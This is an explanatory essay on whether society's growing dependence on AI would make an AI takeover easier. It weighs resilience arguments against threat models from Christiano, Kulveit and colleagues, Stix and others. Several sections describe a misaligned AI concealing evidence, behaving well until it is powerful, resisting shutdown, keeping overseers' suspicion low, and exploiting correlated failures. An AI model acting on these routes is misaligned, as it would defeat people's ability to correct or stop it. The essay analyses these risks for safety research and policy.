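# Would society have time to adapt? Dependence on AI and the difficulty of an AI takeover

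## How dependence on AI could bear on a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over decisions that matter to humanity, against human wishes and in a way that humans cannot reverse. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised versions of this worry early in the history of computing. Much of the discussion since then has concerned how capable an AI would have to be, but some writers focus on the society it would have to overcome. Companies, hospitals and governments are handing more of their work to AI systems, and these writers argue that an AI would need less power of its own to take control of a society that already runs on AI. Sceptics answer that societies adapt as people find substitutes for whatever fails, legislatures pass laws, and services recover.

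### Takeover and misalignment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three senses in which people could lose power to AI systems. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Under disenfranchisement, humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This sense comes closest to takeover as the term is used here, since people might stay alive and even comfortable while AI systems made all the important decisions. Bales cautions that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

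The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, uses the wider term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI, without any system working against them. A takeover is active, and according to the argument about dependence, passive loss of control makes it easier. Some losses of control might do limited harm. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades and the internet has not collapsed.

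A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such goals can arise by accident. In one experiment that both reports describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might do more harm by seeking money, computing power and freedom from interference, which help with almost any goal. Bales sets out this argument but doubts part of it, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. The argument does not require malice, and "hostile" below describes how a system's behaviour affects the people who rely on it.

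### The takeover threshold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that a severe loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. The relevant features of the environment are criticality (the importance of whatever the AI interacts with, such as an energy grid or a cloud computing platform), access (the channels through which the AI can affect the world), and permissions (the actions people have authorised it to take).

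The takeover threshold is the least capability and resources with which an AI could take over, given the state of society. The same AI might therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another.

An AI would need far less skill to black out a city if the utility had already put it in charge of the electricity grid. An AI that started outside the grid could also become able to do it, but it would have to find a weakness in the utility's network, break in, work its way from the office computers to the systems that open and close circuit breakers, learn how that particular grid behaves, and stay hidden from the engineers throughout. The AI in charge could skip nearly all of this because it would already have valid credentials and operating data, and the engineers would expect commands to come from it.

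An AI that ran one power grid would still be far from controlling a country. It would have to keep control of the grid after the engineers noticed something wrong, and use that control to gain influence elsewhere. The misaligned AI may also be a different system from the one running the grid. A forecasting program in a control room doesn't help a misaligned model elsewhere unless that model can break into the program or direct it. This separation is less reassuring when many institutions use the same models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. If one of those models were misaligned, it would already be in use at many institutions.

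Joe Carlsmith made the general point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022): which abilities bring real-world power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put a similar thought into notation. They write an AI's effective power as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where *c* stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated to the system, *k* for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and *η* for the surrounding institutions and controls. The expression only lists what might matter. Its authors give *F* no particular form and do not assume that more of any one factor always means more risk. It does make the grid example easier to state: the utility's AI has a high *d* and *r* from the start, so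 it may reach a given level of effective power with a lower *c*.

An AI could therefore cross the threshold either because its capabilities rise or because the threshold falls. Tests of what a model can do in isolation measure only the rise in capabilities.

### What dependence might do

Dependence is the extent to which a function fails or degrades when people withdraw its AI systems or those systems turn hostile. A function here means anything a society needs done, such as supplying water or settling payments. An organisation can use AI heavily without depending on it much. A newspaper that drafts every headline with AI could stop tomorrow with only a slight loss of quality. But if a hospital's AI assigns every bed, operating theatre and shift, and its human schedulers left years ago, losing the AI would disrupt care the same day.

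Dependence might lower the takeover threshold by giving an AI access, as in the grid example. Bales reports that some people take the possibility of a successful takeover seriously partly because AI systems would be numerous and capable, and people would already have handed them a great deal of power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may also have technical access beyond its authorisation, or may influence the person who holds the authority. Requiring human approval offers little protection if the official approves hundreds of requests a day without time to read them.

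Dependence might also make it harmful to switch the AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch is a practical safeguard for a model that runs on known hardware. It works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. Dependence makes the last condition harder to meet. An organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to shut a system down but no workable alternative to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future AI infrastructure to today's power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. It also argues that a government that removed AI from its military would leave the country exposed to rivals that had kept it.

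Dependence can also mean losing the people who could do the work without AI, because they retire or move to other jobs and others never learn the skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which weaker skills lead to more reliance on AI, which weakens the skills further, until going back becomes practically impossible even if the risks have become apparent. This forecast is a strong claim about whole societies. How fast skills fade in practice and how fast people can relearn them are empirical questions.

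These effects often occur together, but they don't have to. A firm can give an AI agent control of its bank accounts on Monday and revoke it on Tuesday, so the access is wide but easy to end. Radiologists might rely on an AI that has no power to act until few of them can read a scan without it. The effects would also help a misaligned AI at different times. Access saves it work at the outset. If switching it off would do a lot of harm, people hesitate after they notice the problem, which gives it more time. The loss of skilled people matters longest, because a society that shut the system down and then could not run its own water supply might have to turn it back on.

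### Loss of service and hostile operation

An AI system can fail the people who depend on it in two ways. In a loss of service, the AI stops because it has broken down, its supplier has withdrawn it, or its operators have switched it off. In hostile operation, the AI keeps running but acts against its users.

When a service stops, its users generally know, often within minutes, and they turn to another supplier, older software or their own staff. Recovery depends on whether those alternatives exist and how soon they can handle the work.

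Stopping a hostile AI would typically take several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical intervention as a sequence in which people detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. They allow that the steps can overlap, and that automatic limits can sometimes act before anyone understands the problem. But each step can go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists providing false information, concealing actions and resisting shutdown among the things a misaligned system might do, so if an AI runs a power grid, engineers who check the grid through the AI's own displays may see nothing wrong. If many copies of the AI are running, stopping one achieves little. Shutting the AI down also doesn't undo what people and other machines have already done based on its output.

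Once operators have shut the hostile system out, they lose the service it provided. Recovery from hostile operation therefore includes recovery from a loss of service, plus the time needed beforehand to detect the problem and decide what to do. A misaligned AI might exploit this by keeping the service running for as long as nobody interfered with it. Operators would then have to cut off the service deliberately, with imperfect evidence that they needed to.

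Most of what societies know about failing infrastructure comes from storms, faults and outages, all of which resemble a loss of service. A quick recovery from an outage is good evidence that substitutes exist, but much weaker evidence that people would detect hostile operation of a service or agree to end it.

### Two views and four conditions

The lowered-threshold thesis is the claim that society's dependence on AI reduces the takeover threshold. If an AI already operates essential services, and people can't switch it off without serious harm or easily do its work themselves, it needs less capability and fewer resources of its own to take control. The thesis is comparative, so it could be true even if every existing system remained far below the threshold.

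The resilience view is the sceptical claim that dependence on AI does not make takeover much easier, because societies would pass laws, find other ways of doing the work AI did, and recover. Its holders can accept that the losses might be heavy, but they expect people to find these alternatives before the losses become permanent.

Part of the sceptical case is the objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe assume unhindered technological progress and leave out the society in which the technology develops. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes closer to the resilience view. It argues that if people lose influence to AI bit by bit, they will understand the problem far better as it unfolds and can respond then, with powerful AI to help them. But the same passage says that in a takeover "it may be too late to respond"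 by the time the risk is apparent, and it counts on help from AI only if there is no severe misalignment. The argument therefore appears not to apply to a takeover by a misaligned AI.

The resilience view may depend on failures being slow, visible, partial and unplanned. If so, it could be right about most technological problems and still offer little reassurance about a takeover.

"Slow" here means that the trouble takes longer to develop than people need to respond to it. Dependence might build up over twenty years and the failure happen in an afternoon, so a society that had comfortably kept pace with the build-up could still be helpless when the failure came. Legislation is an obvious source of delay, since major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the best AI systems are improving significantly from month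 to month.

A danger is visible if the people responsible know about it early enough to act. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) considers a takeover so gradual that people do not quite realise they are losing control until society is almost entirely dependent on AI. In that scenario, the slow pace does not help because nobody uses the time. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that waiting until the risk becomes clear might not leave enough time to prepare, at least if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly behave well only to appear aligned.

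When a failure is partial, the regions or sectors that still work can help the rest. Repair crews come from the next county, and a hospital with power takes patients from one without it. Dependence on a few shared models threatens this arrangement because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a common cause can bring down many functions together even if none of them disrupts the others. Nobody can yet estimate this danger well. In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found no established method for modelling the consequences of a single point of failure in AI.

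A failure is unplanned if no adversary chose its timing or form. An ice storm would hit while spare transformers are out of stock only by chance, whereas a misaligned AI with some ability to plan could wait for such a shortage or cause one.

The resilience view might still hold if one condition, or even two, were not met. A regional blackout is sudden, but it is also obvious and limited, and people usually cope. How far one condition can make up for the loss of another depends largely on how long a function can run without its AI and how long people need to replace what the AI did. Losing the condition that failure be unplanned could mean losing the other three as well, because an adversary able to plan would have reason to make the failure fast, hidden and widespread.

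## The case that society would adapt

Proponents of the resilience view doubt that a misaligned AI would get the chance to plan such a failure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but remained under human control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stay in control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

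### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to adopt the products, and their use then spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits change. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, so a sudden jump in what models can do would not produce an equally sudden jump in what society relies on them for.

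The main historical example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The two authors had earlier listed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, shows why organisations hesitate. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether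 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that the doctor had already made.

How fast organisations are adopting AI is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that adoption could in principle be too fast for regulators to intervene in time, though in 2025 they knew of no consequential task where this had happened.

### Capability without power

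The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns control. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. Writers who worry about superintelligence often assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they focus on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

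They borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, so an AI that plans maintenance at a power station could propose a schedule but could not open a circuit breaker. A fail-safe puts equipment into a safe state when something malfunctions. Auditors check systems periodically, monitors alert people to odd behaviour, and designers make actions reversible where they can. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without scrutiny or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor replaced it. They expect market forces to encourage much of this control, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to cover what the market doesn't.

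If this worked, AI could be useful almost everywhere while rarely holding dangerous authority. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, *c* could rise while *d* and *r* stayed low, and the takeover threshold would not have to fall as AI use spread.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader could reject slow diffusion and still accept the case for control. They also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. Their original essay leaves out military AI. This is a serious omission for the question of takeover, because armed forces control some of the most dangerous equipment and are under pressure to match their rivals.

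### Resilience or nonproliferation

For the harms that get past these controls, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They reject nonproliferation, which would use licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They consider it unenforceable because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave fewer suppliers, so many applications would share one model and its flaws. Computer worms exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s, when many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

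Their resilience measures include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents. They expect these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about promoting competition and open models, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This creates a trade-off for a society that depends on AI, because more suppliers would give a hospital an alternative when one failed, but would also give more people access to capable models.

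### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation more exactly, as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. In climate policy, the equivalent is preparing for a warmer world rather than cutting emissions. The researchers think society will have to rely more on adaptation as AI gets cheaper to develop and harder to control. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

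In their framework, harm follows a chain: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Society can adapt at the last three links. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails and letting very few employees open sensitive files. If the thief gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can serve as a remedy by making the stolen material less useful to a buyer.

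Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to loss of control to AI decision-makers. Nobody intends any harm. Institutions find that AI makes decisions more cheaply or effectively than people, and they hand it the work of board members, policymakers and military commanders. The AI's work then becomes so hard to check that they bring in AI auditors too. The initial harm occurs when AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the eventual result could be an existential catastrophe if the systems are misaligned.

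Governments could bar AI from certain roles until it had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. Other defences include human involvement in important decisions, rigorous audits and protection for whistleblowers. Government agencies could also remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, the way antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about their merits. The remedy looks the weakest. When a criminal steals from an arms manufacturer, the government is still intact and can respond, but in the loss-of-control example the government may itself be one of the institutions that has handed over its decisions. The agency would have to recognise harmful decisions after people had lost the ability to oversee them, and without relying on the same AI. Avoidance and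 defence don't have this problem, because people would use them while they could still judge what the AI was doing.

Adaptation also takes repeated effort. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, develops possible responses, implements the best ones, and measures the results, which start the next round. They call a society resilient if it can run this cycle well. The cycle can be slow. For example, governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some damage may be permanent even if a problem goes unchecked only briefly. Their recommendations include releasing new models in stages, to give people more time to adapt, and using AI for defence.

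### Public resistance

Some sceptics, such as Petr Jedlička in *Why do we need social singularity?*, his critique of gradual scenarios, expect people to fight the spread of AI before it goes too far. One of the models he criticises, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, has AI improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity. They say openly that the model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. His main targets are two other accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control of society. He objects that feedback in these accounts always makes the danger worse and that hardly anyone resists. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in its industry in 2023.

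This gives the resilience view less support than it may seem. Jedlička argues that society would react, not that it would recover. He mentions resilience when summarising Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which harms from AI erode it. In Jedlička's account, the conflict could go either way, and authorities that suppressed a revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people and companies who would defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. Such a bloc would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this doesn't guarantee that they will escape one set by AI that can outthink them.

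The mechanisms he describes may take years or decades to have an effect, and he doesn't rule out takeover attempts in the meantime. If an attempt lasted a week, public resistance would help mainly through whatever limits on AI it had already won.

### The argument as premises

The resilience view draws on all of this, though its proponents emphasize different parts. A fairly complete version has eight premises. A premise "needs time" if it holds only when people have enough time to act after the first sign of danger and before the loss becomes permanent.

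1. Dependence on AI grows slowly enough for institutions to notice and respond. (Needs time.)
2. When an AI system fails, its users can find a substitute, such as another product or an older method. (Needs time.)
3. People can learn, or relearn, the work that the AI was doing. (Needs time.)
4. Legislatures and regulators can restrict a dangerous use of AI before it becomes irreversible. (Needs time.)
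5. People keep legal authority over AI systems and can order their withdrawal. (Does not need time.)
6. People physically control the plant, including the switches, the valves and the power supply to the computers. (Does not need time.)
7. Rival companies provide AI, so no single system is indispensable. (Does not need time, provided that the rival's system is already connected.)
8. Least privilege, fail-safes and similar limits restrict what an AI can do before anyone has noticed a problem. (Does not need time.)

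The conclusion is that dependence does not make takeover much easier.

### What survives without time

Suppose the first four premises fail. A city's water company runs its pumps and chemical dosing through an AI, and the AI turns hostile. If the dosing pump has a mechanical stop that prevents it from delivering a poisonous amount, the stop may limit the damage at once (premise 8). The managers have the authority to withdraw the AI, and an engineer can cut the power to its computers. All of this could take only a few minutes.

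Legal authority and physical control would end the attack, but somebody would still have to run the plant. If the company has a second system on standby, or staff who can work the valves themselves, the water supply continues. Otherwise, it must connect a new system or train new operators before supply can resume, which brings back premises 2 and 3.

Rival providers offer only limited protection. A competitor may lack the computing capacity to take on all of a failed company's customers in the same week, and its model may have the same flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about a company so dominant that its failure could "take down civilization with it", and give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device.

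Much of the view that society would adapt still holds, but only if society prepares in advance. Mechanical stops, standby systems and narrow permissions work however fast the failure is, because people have already done the slow work of setting them up. A society that had prepared in this way could stop a hostile AI and carry on without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since by resilience they mean action taken before harm occurs. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) goes further. They wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and both groups agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a country should not let an AI run its power grid, and that it has good reasons not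 to. They do not claim that a country could safely do this and recover if the AI turned hostile.

This leaves two real disagreements with people who fear a takeover. One is whether control can work on AI far more capable than people. *AI 2027* predicts that methods other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that control without alignment is enough. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies deploy AI that matches top humans at virtually everything.

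The other disagreement is over whether societies will prepare. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor sound less confident in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the federal government is good at any of these. They also point out that attackers don't have to go through organisational adoption, so slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

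### Learning from small failures

Sceptics respond to the worry about preparation by arguing that small failures usually come before large ones, giving people a reason to prepare and some idea of what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Organisations give a system more responsibility as it proves reliable, so a badly designed one should fail before it can do much harm.

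This kind of learning has happened before. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and the damage ran to billions of dollars. The response, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their later essay, was better browsers and operating systems, faster repair of flaws, and rewards for people who reported them, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

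But people can learn from a failure only if they know what caused the harm. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether a self-driving car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Critics have blamed its algorithms for many social harms, but researchers still dispute how much the algorithms contribute, and regulators have been slow to act. Society also needs enough time after a small failure to fix the problem before a large one happens.

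A misaligned AI poses a harder problem if it behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, because it would pass the early tests that catch the paperclip robot. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's internal workings, and can use AI to help detect it. This answer is reasonable for a model that deceives clumsily, since each lie developers catch is a small failure they can learn from, but it is weaker for a model that deceives well enough to escape detection. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that on the current trajectory AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss.

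The argument that society would learn from small failures is stronger for fallbacks than for the AI itself. A hospital that loses its scheduling software for a day because of a faulty update may start keeping paper copies of its rotas. Those copies would be just as useful if it had to shut out a hostile AI.

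## The case that dependence makes takeover easier

A hospital can fall back on paper rotas only if it still employs people who can run its wards from them. The case for the lowered-threshold thesis starts with the pressure on institutions to do without such people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well mainly because they could not function without people. This reason weakens as AI does more of the work.

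### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues say that people influence large institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because the institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less money to influence what firms produce.

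Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can therefore give their citizens less attention. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its citizens even less. This comparison is the closest thing the argument has to a historical test, but it supports only a modest claim. Oil states still need people to guard their palaces and run their ministries, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that stopped needing people.

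As society comes to depend more on AI, withdrawing it becomes more disruptive. Institutions also come to depend less on people, which weakens the strikes, votes and refusals through which people could insist on withdrawing it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one, because the connections that would let it do so can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. Similarly, if a government taxed AI companies to pay an income to everyone who had lost a job, it would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them for revenue.

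### From lost influence to takeover

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence in this way "without any coordinated power-seeking", even if each AI did what its owner asked. Their argument therefore doesn't establish the lowered-threshold thesis, which is about how much a misaligned AI would need to take control.

The argument from dependence to takeover requires three further claims. At least one AI must have goals that lead it to seek control. It must be able to use the positions people have handed to AI, either by holding them itself or by directing the systems that do. And people must be unable to take those positions back after they notice what it is doing.

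If all three are true, gradual disempowerment would make a takeover much easier. A general planning a coup needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. An AI that already ran the army's weapons and the ministries' paperwork would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### The price of switching off

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, explains why people might be unable to take back positions they have given to AI. Managers first let AI write emails, then run projects, and later supervise departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. The paper calls the result "irreversible entanglement" because society can no longer give up AI without risking collapse. People hand over authority in small decisions that each save time or money, so no AI has to seize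 anything.

A simple calculation shows how this could protect a misaligned AI. Let *p* be the probability, in the officials' judgement, that the AI is misaligned. Let *C* be the cost of shutting it down and *H* the harm it will do if it is misaligned and keeps running. Officials who compare expected losses should shut it down when

*p* > *C*/*H*

If the cost of a shutdown, *C*, is 1 per cent of the harm, *H*, a 1 per cent suspicion is enough to justify it. If dependence raises the cost to 40 per cent of the harm, officials need to be 40 per cent sure, and an AI that conceals evidence can much more easily keep their suspicion below that level. Dependence would probably raise *H* too, since an AI in charge of more things can do more damage, and if *H* rose in proportion to *C*, the required suspicion would not change. But the cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate, while experts will dispute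 the harm, so officials may well give the harm too little weight.

The word "irreversible" may be too strong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with power grids shows that stopping all use of AI at once would be ruinous. A country that depends on AI might still withdraw it over ten years, one port or hospital at a time, and retrain people as it went. It is less clear whether the country would choose to do this while its rivals kept using AI.

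### The state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes where this process might lead. It says society is in a "state of vulnerability" when a sufficiently advanced AI has, or could acquire without human help, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. Roughly speaking, at least one existing AI would already be above the takeover threshold. People could create this state by deploying AI too widely, or an AI could create it by getting around the limits on its access.

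Stix and colleagues compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg. The spark could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an error not caused by a wrong goal. A pure malfunction might cause enormous damage, but it would not normally leave an AI in control, so misalignment matters more for a takeover.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Stix and colleagues want developers to give each AI only the permissions it needs. Unlike them, they expect those limits to erode, because developers give up more by restricting an AI as it improves. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and think that once the limits are gone, a loss of control would be very likely eventually, because nobody can guarantee that nothing will ever trigger one.

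How worrying this is depends on whether the risk stays constant. If each of 1,000 deployments carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. But if the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved each year after, the total could never exceed 2 per cent. A risk that never reaches zero can therefore be small overall if safety improves quickly enough. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of the risk, and they describe their reasoning about these pathways as speculative. Their definition of loss of control also includes some disasters that people could eventually contain, which would not be takeovers. They recommend avoiding the vulnerable state if possible, and otherwise using monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans to prevent disaster indefinitely.

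### Correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason why AI systems might seek control and describes a way in which dependence would help them. Machine learning searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. He argues that an AI that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because performing well would get people to use it. If developers favoured systems that seemed honest, it would have a reason to seem honest. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system, but he finds it very plausible that training would do so by default.

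At first these systems would gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one would fail openly. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money, or an automated police system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. The resilience view depends on people learning from such incidents. But Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take more drastic measures.

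Eventually, in his scenario, society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems break down together. Before that point, an influence-seeking AI does best by behaving well, because people would survive its rebellion and get rid of it. Past that point, it may do better by trying to control whatever remains after a breakdown. Many systems could change their behaviour for this reason without communicating, so the scenario requires AI that seeks power but doesn't strictly require a conspiracy.

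Christiano expects the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. In his scenario, a few AI systems go wrong in response to the shock. The damage creates conditions unlike anything in the other systems' training, so they start to fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Societies have recovered from terrible breakdowns before, but this time they would have to do so alongside influence-seeking AI that was probably too sophisticated to remove. To take over, such an AI would only have to cope with the breakdown better than people did, rather than defeat a working society.

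Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layering several alignment techniques works only to the extent that the techniques fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If the same flaw defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten. A backup system built on the same model as the main one may therefore be of little use.

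The weakest part of Christiano's scenario is its timing. An AI that turned on people too early would give them a warning, and if there were many influence-seeking systems, at least one would probably misjudge the moment. Christiano says that any precise picture of catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. In the comments beneath *What failure looks like*, he says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

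### The point of no return

Some threats damage the means of stopping them. A hacker inside a company's network might read the security team's messages, delete the logs, and then lock the administrators out, with each step making the next harder to prevent. Some writers on existential risk call this a disempowerment spiral. To stop a threat, a society has to notice it, coordinate a response and carry it out. Dependence on AI could put all three at risk if people learned about the danger from AI summaries, discussed it over networks that AI managed, and relied on AI-run services to respond.

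In a spiral like this, the point of no return comes before the visible collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat grows by a tenth of its size every month. People can remove ten units a month, minus a tenth of the threat's size, because it hampers their response. At 40 units, the threat grows by 4 and people remove 6, so it shrinks, but at 60 units it grows by 6 and they remove only 4. The point of no return is 50 units, but people can still remove some of the threat until it reaches 100, so at 60 they might believe they were coping.

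In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, argued for planning around the point of no return. This is the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and it might come years before an AI controls anything. In one of his examples, the AI systems are still weak and narrow, but they make so much money that nobody can overcome the political opposition to slowing down or to keeping them out of powerful positions. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case any single date is an approximation.

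People may not know when they have passed this point, because they find out whether they still have authority only when they try to use it. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find it ignored. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions. A government could find out sooner by holding regular drills in switching off its AI, unless the AI could tell a drill from a real shutdown.

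### Whether more time would help

Proponents of the lowered-threshold thesis can argue that slowing down would not by itself solve the problem of an early deadline, because competition would lead people to use the extra time to become more dependent. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that insisted on strict human oversight would probably lose business to one that didn't. Christiano likewise expects states that slow down AI to fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence.

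A long warning could even do harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If everyone believed AI would read all medical scans in ten years, fewer students would train as radiologists, and hospitals might need the AI by then even if it read scans poorly.

Governments could forbid some of this. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable a forbidden use is, the more a company gains by getting around the rule. Kulveit and colleagues still think it is possible to intervene, especially if countries coordinate.

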